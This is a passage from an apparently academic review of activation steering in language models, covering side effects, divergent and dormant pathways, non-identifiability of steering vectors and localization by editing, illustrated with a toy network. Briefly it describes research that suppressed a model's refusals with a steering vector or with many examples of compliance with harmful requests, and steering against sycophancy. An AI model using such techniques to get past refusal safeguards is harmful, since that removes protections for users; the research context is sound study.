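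Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods of changing a model's behaviour, including plain prompting. They measured how clearly the answers expressed a chosen concept and how far other qualities suffered. In both models tested, no activation method expressed the concept more strongly than their best prompting method without causing more side effects overall. Their results for the smaller model, on scales from 0 to 2, include:

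| Method | Gain in concept, English | Gain in concept, other languages | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| A-PSR, a trained vector whose strength varies by token | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 |

Prompting produced three times the gain of the difference-of-averages vector with less than half the loss of relevance. Expressing the concept therefore can't fully explain the vector's loss, because prompting would then have caused a similar loss.

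At low strengths, some vectors improved scores unrelated to their concept, and reversing the vector removed or reversed the improvement. General damage to the model should have much the same effect in both directions, so it doesn't explain everything either. Yang and colleagues suggest that the vectors contained other concepts.

In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, Raedler, Li and colleagues steered models away from social stereotypes. In models with only their initial training, steering suppressed stereotyped outputs, as intended. In models with further training, it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, but aggregate scores hid this difference. They use the term "intervention fidelity" for the degree to which an edit does what its designer intended. They suspect that further training confines activations to fewer directions, which makes unrelated behaviours harder to separate.

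### Side effects are not always confounders

All these experiments measure changes in behaviour, whereas Woodward's definition concerns the causes of one outcome. A side effect counts against a label only if it comes from a separate cause that also affects the target behaviour. Some of the 36 changes that came with initiative may be consequences of initiative, and others may have no influence on it. Ong and colleagues didn't test how much of each vector's intended effect depended on the unintended ones. Their results show that steering vectors often change more than the behaviour they are named after, but not how often the name is wrong.

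A test that finds no side effects can also mislead. The vector that Yuan and Vlachos tested would probably have passed a check on general-knowledge questions, because those answers don't include the word "contradiction", but it failed on questions that used the same two answer words.

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) studied steering vectors for several biases, including the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A vector for one bias reduced others somewhat, but the matching vector always worked best. Each vector therefore seems to contain something specific to its own bias and something shared with the others. At a suitable strength, steering corrected 7% to 20% of the errors that the biases had caused and left at least 90% of correct answers intact.

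The toy vector is similar, since two thirds of its effect comes through falsehood. But someone who used it to measure how strongly the falsehood signal affects the answers would get 3 instead of 2, which is 50% too high. They could calculate this error only if they knew what share of the vector's effect comes through falsehood.

Researchers can also look for side effects more thoroughly than psychologists can. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a method that compares a model's answers before and after a change and uses statistical tests to filter out chance differences. Ong and colleagues predicted some side effects without steering the model, using only its activations on ordinary text. For the 10% of effects they predicted to be largest, they got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50%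 to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. These methods still depend on which prompts and behaviours researchers choose to examine. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, testing only in English would have missed more than half of the loss of relevance that the difference-of-averages vector caused in other languages.

### Holding the other variables fixed

Networks have a further advantage over brains, which is that a researcher can hold parts of them still. Eronen argued that psychologists can realistically do this only for groups, and that group results don't reveal causes in any one person. With a network, a researcher can run one prompt without the edit, save any internal value, and write it back during the edited run. In the toy network this settles the matter:

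| Edit | Change in falsehood signal | Change in tone | Change in y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add (1, 1, 0, 0) | +1 | +1 | +3 |
| Add (1, 1, 0, 0), then restore h2 | +1 | 0 | +2 |

The method works because we know that h2 is tone. In a real model, the researcher would first have to find a direction for tone, probably with another contrast set, which may have its own flaws. If the formal statements in that set are also the false ones, the tone vector will also be (1, 1, 0, 0). Subtracting it from the falsehood vector leaves nothing, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the effect came entirely from tone.

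At the edited layer, adding a steering vector moves the activation along one direction and leaves its position along every perpendicular direction unchanged. This doesn't show that the edit changes only one concept, because the number of variables it changes depends on which variables we choose to count. In the toy example, let p be the average of h1 and h2, and let q be half their difference, (h1 − h2)/2. Adding (1, 1, 0, 0) raises p by 1 and leaves q, h3 and h4 unchanged. The edit therefore changes only one variable when we describe the activation with p and q, even though it changes both falsehood and tone.

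Some controls do account for unknown causes. Baetu points out that biologists rarely know all the influences on an outcome. They compare a treated sample with an otherwise identical untreated one, so that unknown influences act equally on both. Steering experiments do this almost perfectly, because they can run the same model on the same prompts with and without steering. But the comparison rules out only differences that existed before the treatment, so steering could still make a second change that affects the outcome.

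Biologists also use sham treatments. When they add a virus to cells by gently shaking the dish, they shake a second dish without the virus. Random vectors of the same length serve this purpose in steering by showing that the effect doesn't come from disturbing the model in general. But just as shaking the second dish wouldn't reveal a contaminant in the virus sample, a random vector doesn't reveal whether an honesty vector also changes tone. Researchers have to suspect tone in particular to detect that. Yuan and Vlachos suspected the answer word, whose score is easy to find in any model and to change by itself. Researchers can test an honesty vector in the same way for formality, length or caution, but passing those tests rules out only the properties they thought to test.

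## What if steering puts the model in a state it never reaches by itself?

In the toy network, h3 is 0 on every real input, but adding (0, 0, 2, 0) raises the score for a false answer by 3. The control claim is therefore true of this edit, but the mediation claim is false. The edited activation is a divergent state, one outside the range that real inputs produce. The route through h3 is a dormant pathway, one that is inactive on real inputs but can be activated by an edit.

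This edit changes only h3, so it isn't fat-handed. On Woodward's definition, h3 counts as a cause of the score because some possible intervention on it changes the score. But h3 stays constant unless someone edits the model, so it can't explain any difference between ordinary answers.

The standard recipe would never produce this vector, because h3 averages 0 in both groups of any contrast set. It is less clear whether a vector built from real activations can activate a dormant pathway.

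### Natural values in unnatural combinations

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, showed that activation values from real inputs can combine into a state that no input reaches. Suppose a model's natural activations for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin. Two of these activations are (r, 0) and (0, r). Taking the first coordinate from the first and the second coordinate from the second gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because its distance from the centre is √2 times r.

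Grant and colleagues proved that every convex shape (one with no dents or holes) has the same problem as the disc, except boxes with sides parallel to the axes. In all the others, some swap of coordinates lands outside the shape. So even though an interchange intervention sets each variable to a value that really occurs, those values may never occur together.

They also measured divergence in language models for three methods: adding the difference between average activations, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and distributed alignment search, which trains a subspace so that swapping it between inputs gives a desired output. For each method, they calculated how far, on average, the edited activations would have to move to match the natural ones. All three distances were larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations.

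Grant and colleagues point out that divergence from the model's normal states doesn't by itself make a method invalid. The autoencoder result also doesn't apply directly to Templeton and colleagues' clamping, because they added back whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. But clamping a feature to ten times its highest normal value creates a separate divergence.

### When leaving the natural range matters

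Some divergence makes no difference to the output. For a given set of states, Grant and colleagues define the behavioural null space as all the changes that can be added to any of those states without altering the output. In the toy network, it includes every change to h4. It also includes adding 0.5 to h3, which is too little to pass the threshold of 1.

Some changes in the null space are less obvious. Adding (1, −2, 0, 0) raises y by 2 through the falsehood signal and lowers it by 2 through tone, so y stays the same. It would be wrong to conclude from this edit that the falsehood signal has no effect. Grant and colleagues regard such changes as harmless to claims about what part of the network computes overall, but not to claims about the steps inside it.

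Their main example of harmful divergence uses the standard recipe. A small network turns a state (a, b, c, d) into three units:

- unit 1 = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)
- unit 2 = max(0, b − 0.5)
- unit 3 = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The score is the sum of the units, and a score above 0 means "class A". There are two real inputs of class A and two of class B. Subtracting the average B state from the average A state gives the steering vector (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), which the researchers added to both B inputs:

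| Input | State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering succeeds on both B inputs. On B2 it works through unit 1, which A1 also uses, but on B1 it works only through unit 3, which no real input activates. So a vector built entirely from real activations can activate a dormant pathway. A researcher who looked only at the output could not tell the two successes apart.

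Grant and colleagues checked their diagnosis by moving the steered state to the nearest mixture of real A states, and the effect disappeared. This check is weaker than it looks because no real input reaches that mixture either. It is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of A1 and A2, and it scores 0 although both real A states score above 0.

A dormant pathway can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. An extended version of the network has a third possible answer, C, and its output also depends on a number supplied by the context. Steering B1 produces A, as intended, when the number is below 0.75, but produces C when it is above 0.75. The unedited network never gives C while the number is below 1. Tests that only used numbers below 0.75 would miss this effect. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing edits in varied contexts and reporting any divergence outside the null space.

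They also propose a counterfactual latent loss to reduce divergence while training a subspace for swaps. It penalizes edited activations for being far from the average of natural activations that already have the values the edit is meant to produce. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the edited activations closer to natural ones without making the swaps less accurate.

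In a synthetic task with ten classes, one subspace was trained on behaviour alone and another on a version of the penalty alone. Both were over 99% accurate, but the penalty cut divergence from 0.032 to 0.007. The penalty also helped when a subspace was trained on one group of classes and tested on another. Divergence in training accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new group.

Grant and colleagues warn that steering may still activate dormant pathways even when divergence is reduced. The penalty also requires researchers to know which inputs put the model in the target state. This is easy for ten labelled classes but much harder for a concept like honesty.

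### Could a prompt produce the same state?

Users normally influence a model only by writing prompts, so a natural state can be defined as one that some prompt produces. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steered states are almost never natural in this sense. A model with a limited context window accepts a finite number of prompts, and each prompt produces one activation at a given layer and position. The natural activations are therefore separate points in a continuous space. A steered state is natural only if adding the vector to one of these points lands exactly on another, which happens with probability zero.

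The proof covers models whose internal functions are smooth in a strict sense, and whose weights started out random and then went through a finite amount of training. For vectors made by the standard recipe, it also assumes that:

- each group in the contrast set contains at least two texts
- the texts are not all the same length
- no position has the same token in every text of a group.

Mishra and colleagues say that practical contrast sets meet the conditions on length and tokens. Chat models usually wrap every prompt in the same formatting tokens, which strictly speaking breaks the last condition, but the result probably doesn't depend on that.

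The first condition excludes an easy case in which steering exactly reproduces a natural activation. If the vector is the activation for "Love" minus the activation for "Hate", adding it to the activation for "Hate" gives the activation for "Love". But Mishra and colleagues also proved that, even after such a match, the steered and natural activations almost surely differ at the next token.

The theorem also applies to a vector too short to change any answer, so it can't show that a steered state is unusual in any way that matters. A number picked at random between 0 and 1 is almost surely not a six-digit decimal, but it is always within half a millionth of one. Similarly, a state that no prompt reaches exactly may still be very close to one that a prompt does reach. Mishra and colleagues leave this question to future work. Their proof also doesn't account for the rounding that computers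 do, although a model with coarsely rounded weights gave similar experimental results.

Their experiments give some evidence about how far steered activations are from those a prompt can produce. They steered three small models with one vector that suppressed refusal and another that produced an "evil" persona. Then they used an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from its activations, one token at a time, by trying every token in the vocabulary. It recovered the prompts from natural activations but found no match for the steered ones, even at the first token. When they took the nearest token at each position instead, they mostly got back the original prompt, which produced the model's ordinary answer. The search considered only prompts of the same length as the original.

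Mishra and colleagues also tried longer prompts, placing up to 64 examples of compliance with harmful requests before a new request. With 32 or more examples, a small Llama model often stopped refusing, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. They conclude that steering and prompting reach a similar result by different means. But their distance measure includes every difference between two activations, even differences in the behavioural null space, and 64 examples change much besides the model's willingness to comply. The steered and prompted activations could be far apart overall and still agree in whatever respect makes the model comply.

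### Directions trained to have an effect

The argument about dormant pathways was first made about swaps, not steering. Researchers were using distributed alignment search to find single directions that seemed to carry a concept. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this method can find a direction that works for the wrong reason. In the paper's smallest example, an input x produces the state (h1, h2, h3) = (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h2 + h3, which equals x. Only h3 carries the signal. The value of h1 also varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and h2 could affect the output but is always 0.

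Suppose a researcher runs this network on the input 1 and swaps in values from the input 5:

| Direction swapped | State | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h1 and h2 in equal parts | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Swapping along the combined direction works perfectly, although neither h1 nor h2 carries the signal. The difference in h1 between the two inputs determines how far the swap moves the state, and that movement also moves h2 away from 0. A swap along a direction found by training can therefore activate a dormant pathway.

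Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2. Given "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". The researchers replaced the model's activation along a trained direction in one layer with its value from a sentence with the names in the other order. This reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but replacing all the activations inside that layer increased the preference by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on later calculations, the reduction fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7%, and by 127.5% after the same removal. They accepted that direction as one the model really uses.

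In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected to calling these cases illusions. They argued that natural activations usually vary partly in ways that later layers ignore, so a faithful direction will often include an ignored part. When they applied the removal test to h3 in the three-unit network, the output fell from 5 to 1.8, so the test would reject the one direction that everybody agrees is genuine.

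That figure depends on leaving the remaining part of the direction at its reduced length. If we rescale both candidate directions to length one after the removal, they become identical, and each gives the full output of 5. Either way, the test does not distinguish the genuine direction from the suspicious one in this network.

Wu and colleagues also considered the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the swap changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts of the model may contribute to the same task, so a part can matter even if swapping it alone doesn't change the answer.

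The whole-layer swap matters more to the mediation claim than whether the effect is called an "illusion". If replacing all the activations inside the layer doesn't move the answer towards the other name, the layer's natural variation as a whole doesn't help produce the difference between the two answers. The trained direction might still do something in normal operation that the rest of the layer cancels out. Makelov and colleagues considered this unlikely, because the same exact cancellation would have to occur in many layers.

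Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turned the comparison with the whole state into a general test. They proved that the effects of swapping perpendicular parts of an activation approximately add up to the effect of swapping all of it. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if swapping the rest has an effect of the opposite sign. In the three-unit network, swapping h3 adds 4 to the output, swapping the suspicious direction adds another 4, and swapping the remaining perpendicular direction subtracts 4, for a total of 4, the same as swapping the whole state.

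Training that rewards ever larger effects tends to select such parts. When a small Qwen model judged film reviews, swapping one trained direction in its final state moved the answer three times as far as swapping the entire state. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the training goal, from the largest effect to the natural one. This removed most of the excess across fourteen models.

A steering vector computed as a difference of averages isn't trained this way, but researchers usually choose the layer and strength that work best, which may also favour unnatural effects, though less strongly. Successful steering also doesn't identify a unique vector, since *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) describes large families of vectors with indistinguishable effects.

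### Evidence that steering uses ordinary pathways

If steering worked mainly through dormant pathways, there would be little reason to expect it to combine with prompting in a simple way. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found that it does. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would make various statements, some of them typical of a personality such as narcissism. Before each question they showed it up to 128 examples of answers that fitted the personality, and they steered it at different strengths. The log-odds of the matching answer (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the other answer) closely followed this formula:

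log-odds = am + b + γN^(1−α)

Here m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and a, b, γ and α are constants fitted to the data. Bigelow and colleagues interpret the log-odds as the model's belief that the personality applies. On this view, steering changes the belief the model starts with, and examples add evidence.

Suppose, using invented values, that b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the model needs 16 examples to reach even odds, because √16 = 4. If steering adds 2, it needs only 4. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. Its predictions of the number of examples needed to reach even odds correlated at 0.97 with the measured numbers.

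The matching answer was "yes" for half the statements and "no" for the other half, so the vector can't have worked just by favouring one word. But additive effects don't rule out a dormant pathway, because the effects of h3 and the falsehood signal in the toy network also add up.

The response to weak steering is better evidence. Between strengths of −1 and 1, the effect grew roughly in proportion to the strength, and reversing the vector reversed the effect, whereas adding 0.5 to h3 or subtracting any amount from it does nothing. The proportional response counts against pathways that need strong steering, but not against all dormant pathways, since h2 in the three-unit network is dormant and has no threshold.

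The formula held only at steering strengths up to 3 for some personalities and up to 1.5 for others. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that stronger steering pushes activations out of the region where the model represents the belief as a direction. Steering also worked only in one or a few layers and had no clear effect in some other models.

Mishra and colleagues object that steering and examples can't be equivalent inside the model if no set of examples reproduces a steered state. Both findings can be true, because the formula describes the model's answers, and different internal states can lead to the same answers.

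Steering can also take the model outside its natural range when it moves the activation in a straight line between two natural states. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, studied questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average activations for the seven possible answers form a loop, in the order of the week. The researchers moved the activation from one day to another, such as Tuesday to Friday, either in a straight line or around the loop. Moving it around the loop shifted the model's answer gradually through the days in between. Moving it in a straight line made the answer jump between days that aren't neighbours, and at times made unrelated words more likely than any single day.

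In the same test with months, letters and ages, straight paths produced answer probabilities that were, on average, about 2.8 times as far from the unedited model's as those from curved paths. In a small network that predicts video frames of a car on a hill, a straight path produced a blurred car in the middle, while a curved path moved the car smoothly up the hill.

Both paths start and end at the same natural averages, so the difference comes from the states in between. Steering can therefore produce an unnatural state by being too weak as well as too strong. At full strength, a vector from Tuesday to Friday moves the average Tuesday activation to the average Friday one, but at half strength it leaves the activation inside the loop, where no natural average lies. Similarly, the average of A1 and A2 in the small network above lies between two real A states but doesn't count as A.

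Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, starting with a natural sequence of answer probabilities and searching for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the activations they found scored 0.77 for their match to the loop and 0.42 for their match to a straight line, where 1 is a perfect match. The other three tasks gave the same ordering. This suggests that, at least for these concepts, natural behaviour and natural activations go together. But they restricted the search to 32 of the main directions in which the natural activations vary, so it could not have found a dormant pathway outside them.

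## If different vectors have the same effect, which one is the concept?

If several different vectors make a model's answers equally truthful, a researcher needs a further reason to call one of them the model's concept of honesty. Philosophers discuss a similar problem called multiple realizability, where one higher-level state can arise from many lower-level states. For example, a gas can have the same temperature while its molecules move in many different ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1967 that if pain were by natural law identical to one physical-chemical state, every creature that could feel pain would have to be capable of that state. An octopus could then feel pain only if its very different nervous system could enter the same state as a human brain.

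Some lower-level differences are too slight to matter. *On Multiple Realization* (2017), on the Blog of the APA (the American Philosophical Association), gives the example of two watches, one with a slightly longer minute hand, which don't count as two ways of realizing a watch. A clockwork watch and a quartz watch are better candidates because they keep time by different mechanisms.

Four edits to the toy network show both kinds of difference. Each raises the score for a false answer, y = 2h1 + h2 + 3·max(0, h3 − 1), by 3:

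| Edit | Change in y | Change in y at half strength | Change in y if h1 is restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0, 0, 0) | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| (1.5, 0, 0, 5) | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 2, 0) | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The vectors (1.5, 0, 0, 0) and (1.5, 0, 0, 5) differ only in h4, which is unused, so the difference has no effect. The vectors (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 0) also produce the same score, but the first works partly through tone and the second only through the dormant pathway. A researcher who looked only at y at full strength would see no difference between any of the four.

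### The argument that no steering vector is unique

In February 2026, Venkatesh and Kurapath argued in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that behaviour can never single out one vector. They call a steering vector identifiable if no other vector, apart from a longer or shorter copy, produces the same outputs on every prompt and at every strength. For small edits, the effect of steering is approximately

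change in output scores ≈ αJv

where J, the Jacobian, is a table of how quickly each output score changes as each number in the activation changes. Suppose that some direction v0 has no effect on the scores, so that Jv0 = 0. Then J(v + v0) = Jv + Jv0 = Jv, and v + v0 steers the model exactly as v does. Adding twice v0, or any other multiple, works equally well, so there are infinitely many such vectors.

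The toy network has only one output score. On real inputs J is (2, 1, 0, 0), because h3 is below its threshold and h4 does nothing. The condition Jv0 = 0 then covers three quite different cases:

- Adding (0, 0, 0, 5) makes no difference to anything the network does.
- Adding (−0.5, 1, 0, 0) turns (1.5, 0, 0, 0) into (1, 1, 0, 0), which leaves y the same but moves part of the effect to tone.
- Adding (0, 0, 2, 0) should do nothing according to the approximation, but it raises y by 3, because the approximation ignores the threshold.

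So two vectors that satisfy the equation may still work through different mechanisms, and if the edit is large, their effects may also differ.

Another gap in the argument is that J usually varies from prompt to prompt. For example, a network with two internal numbers, h1 and h2, might compute h1 + h2 on one prompt and h1 − h2 on another. Adding (1, −1) to them leaves the first output unchanged but raises the second by 2. Each prompt has an inert direction, but the two prompts share none. Venkatesh and Kurapath define equivalence over all prompts, so they need directions that are inert on every one. They argue that prompts share such directions because all prompts affect the same small part of the output, but they don't measure this.

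Venkatesh and Kurapath instead measured how many directions the activations vary along. Over 200 prompts, they counted 57 to 63 directions out of 4,096 in a Llama model and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 in a Qwen model. But if each prompt supplies one activation, 200 prompts can't vary along more than 199 directions, so any model of this size would show no variation along most directions. The count also measures variation rather than effect on the output. In the toy network, h4 varies between inputs but has no effect on y, while h3 never varies but can have a large effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether the directions along which activations barely vary are the ones that have no effect on the output.

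### How different were the vectors, and how large were their effects?

Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested the claim by steering the same two models for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They built each vector from 50 pairs of prompts, added a random perpendicular vector of length one, and used classifiers to score the answers for the trait. They compared the scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual scores, and treated anything below 0.2 as negligible. The average d was about 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen over ten random vectors per trait.

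Whether this is surprising depends on the length of v, which the paper doesn't report. If v has length 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 rotates it by less than 6 degrees and lengthens it by about 0.5%. We would expect such a small change to have little effect whether or not the model had a unique honesty direction.

A second test, in the paper's appendix, used perpendicular vectors as long as v and measured the scores for every possible next token. Adding a perpendicular vector to v changed these scores 54% to 105% as much as steering with v had. By the paper's definition, v and the new vector are not equivalent. The traits could still have stayed the same, since a model can choose different words and be just as formal.

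Venkatesh and Kurapath interpret this test differently. They point out that replacing v with a random vector of the same length changed the scores more than adding the perpendicular vector did. The second change was between 0.47 and 0.73 times as large as the first. But adding the perpendicular vector moves the activation by the length of v, while replacing v moves it by about √2 times that length. If every direction mattered equally, the ratio would be 1/√2, or about 0.71, and all five ratios for Qwen are close to that. The ratios for Llama are lower, probably because v affected Llama's scores more than other directions did, and replacing v also removes its effect.

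Their most striking result came from comparing two kinds of vector: the usual difference of averages, and the direction along which the activations varied most. The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Across the pairs compared, it ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet d stayed below 0.27 for every pair. For sentiment in Llama, the cosine was −0.54 and d was 0.19, so two vectors pointing in partly opposite directions seemed to have the same effect.

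The sign of that cosine is partly arbitrary, because either end of a direction of greatest variation can be called positive. But a vector that points largely against the sentiment vector should still tend to lower sentiment, unless its other components compensate. Another possible explanation is that neither vector had much effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unsteered answers score 0.50 for positive sentiment, and that the two vectors change this to 0.52 and 0.49. If individual scores have a spread of 0.2, d is 0.03 / 0.2 = 0.15. The vectors would count as equivalent even though one raises sentiment and the other lowers it.

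To rule this out, a reader needs to know how far each vector moved the score from its unsteered level. Venkatesh and Kurapath plot the unsteered scores for one of their tests and write that steering reliably shifted behaviour, but their tables of d compare steered answers only with other steered answers. A difference of 0.19 between two vectors is minor if steering has an effect of 2, but not if it has an effect of 0.25.

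In a later test on several kinds of prompt, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, more than three times the researchers' threshold. They attribute this to greater variance in the classifiers' scores for these traits. But d already divides by the spread of the scores, so greater spread doesn't by itself make d larger. Overall, the experiments don't show how much a steering vector can change before its effect changes.

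### Different vectors that use the same circuit

Following an edit through the model gives better evidence. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) studied vectors that control whether a model refuses a request. They made the vectors by three methods, one based on a difference of averages and two on training. In the two models where they compared the methods, the vectors were only modestly similar, with cosines between 0.10 and 0.42.

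For each vector, the researchers looked for a circuit, a set of connections between parts of the model that carries the edit's effect to the output. About a tenth of the connections after the edited layer were enough to recover 85% of the effect. The circuits for different vectors overlapped by roughly 90% or more, and a circuit found with one vector recovered most of the effect of another. Random sets of connections twice as large recovered less than 10%. The numbers in the activation that mattered most also overlapped across vectors more than chance would predict.

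The output alone can't provide this kind of evidence. Applied to the toy network, the same method would group (1.5, 0, 0, 0) with (1.5, 0, 0, 5) and separate both from (0, 0, 2, 0). The evidence suggests that much of the difference between the refusal vectors has no effect.

The result has limits, though. Two vectors can use the same connections to carry different signals, as raising and lowering h1 do in the toy network. Cheng and colleagues also studied only refusal, at one layer in each model. A formality vector added at the same layer might use many of the same connections, and then the overlap would be weak evidence about refusal in particular. Finally, these circuits carry the edit, but they may not be the ones that produce refusal when the model isn't being steered.

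### An edit can work in many places

Researchers also use edits to argue about where in a model a concept is located, but edits at many locations can work equally well. The best-known early example concerned facts, and the edits were permanent changes to a model's weights. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts that the model GPT-J could state correctly, such as which country a university is in. To locate each fact in the model, they added noise to the representation of the fact's subject, which made the right answer less likely. They then restored a few neighbouring layers to their original state and measured how much of the answer's probability came back.

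Next, they edited the weights of one layer at a time to make the model give a chosen false answer. If a fact has one location, editing should work best there. At the layer that researchers normally edited, the correlation between how strongly the layer carried the fact and how well the edit worked was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding where the model carried the fact raised this only to 94.8%.

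The edits' average scores were above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for the tracing results to explain. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods and with other goals, such as erasing a fact, where the choice of layer explained less. The tracing results never added more than 3.2 percentage points to the share of variation explained. The researchers concluded that tracing shows where a model carries information, while editing shows where a change can alter what the model expresses. They suggested that many layers could store a fact, even if only some do.

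Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar problem with truthfulness. They used the Alpaca model that Li and colleagues had steered by editing selected attention heads. When they used the same kind of vector as Li and colleagues, editing the 16 heads with the most accurate probes worked much better than editing 16 heads chosen at random from the model's 1,024. This seemed to confirm that the selected heads were special.

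Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit for each group of heads. The random groups often did as well as the selected one, and both came close to the result of training an edit for all the heads. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five worked about as well as the whole set, and none of the five had an accurate probe. Wang and Veitch concluded that a successful edit gives "little to no evidence" that its location encodes the behaviour.

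Their conclusion is right if success is the only evidence, but it doesn't show that the original vectors worked by accident. A trained edit can find a dormant pathway, and these edits also adjusted their strength to each input. Attention heads all add their outputs to the same residual stream, so edits to different heads may also cause similar changes in later layers, much as different vectors reach the same circuit in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

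### When many vectors point to one variable

If the differences between vectors don't change the effect, they can support the view that the model has a higher-level variable which all of the vectors change. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, explains when this is so using the idea of conditional irrelevance. Lower-level details are conditionally irrelevant to an outcome if they affect it in general, but make no further difference once an experimenter has fixed the higher-level variable. For example, if we fix the temperature, pressure and volume of a gas, rearranging its molecules in ways consistent with those values makes almost no difference to its large-scale behaviour. Temperature is still real even though many arrangements of molecules are consistent with it, and those arrangements are a reason to explain the gas's behaviour by its temperature rather than by the position of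 each molecule.

In the toy network, let s = 2h1 + h2. On real inputs y equals s, so if s is 3, y is the same whether h1 is 1.5 and h2 is 0, or both are 1. But suppose the formality of the text depends on h2. Then s isn't enough to predict formality, because these two states have the same s but produce text with different tones. Conditional irrelevance is always relative to an outcome. The vectors (1.5, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) are interchangeable only if we care about false answers and not about tone.

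Adding (0, 0, 2, 0) raises y without changing s, so the irrelevance fails if we count states that only an edit can produce. Woodward allows weaker versions, in which the irrelevance holds for almost all values or for those most likely to occur, and s passes that test. Woodward also warns against merging causes that an experimenter can change or block separately, such as h1 and h2. Blanchard (2020) makes a similar point in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*. When a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks, "it saw red" explains the peck better than "it saw red, or someone tickled it, or someone offered it food".

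Multiple realizability alone does not justify a higher-level variable. In *Batter (Man)ing Fundamentalism* (2023), Woodward imagines that everyday psychology, with its beliefs and desires, is true of human brains and of silicon Martian brains, but only when each is in one very special condition. Its generalizations fail after any slight change in wiring or chemistry. Everyday psychology would then have two realizations, but anyone who wanted to predict behaviour would still have to study neurons and silicon. The generalizations need to survive most of the changes that normally occur at the lower level.

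The same paper discusses ferrets whose visual signals experimenters had rerouted to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The ferrets could still do some visual tasks, but they did worse on some fine discriminations. The philosophers Shapiro and Polger take this difference as a reason to deny that one ability has two realizations. Woodward replies that the two arrangements can be equivalent for some tasks but not others, and that the success on the shared tasks still needs explaining.

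Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that behaviour alone doesn't justify saying that a particular vector represents a concept. But if better experiments confirmed their claim and showed that large perpendicular changes to an honesty vector made no difference to the model's honesty across many prompts, that would be evidence, by the standard above, for a variable that doesn't depend on the exact direction.

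The variable also has to be more than a new name for the test score. To a first approximation, all vectors with the same Jv have the same effect on the output, but this is true by definition. Researchers learn more if vectors chosen for one effect also match in ways nobody selected for. For example, Cheng and colleagues made the refusal vectors to change refusals and then found that they shared a circuit. If two honesty vectors raise a benchmark score equally but only one makes the model flatter its users less, they probably don't change the same variable, and the benchmark can't show which of them, if either, changes honesty.

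## How should the thing being steered be described?

A researcher who reports that "raising honesty" changed a model's answers has chosen to describe the edit as a change in honesty. Someone else could describe the same edit as a change in caution, or in thousands of separate numbers. This choice of variable affects which causal conclusions follow, because some variables have no definite effect even under a perfect intervention.

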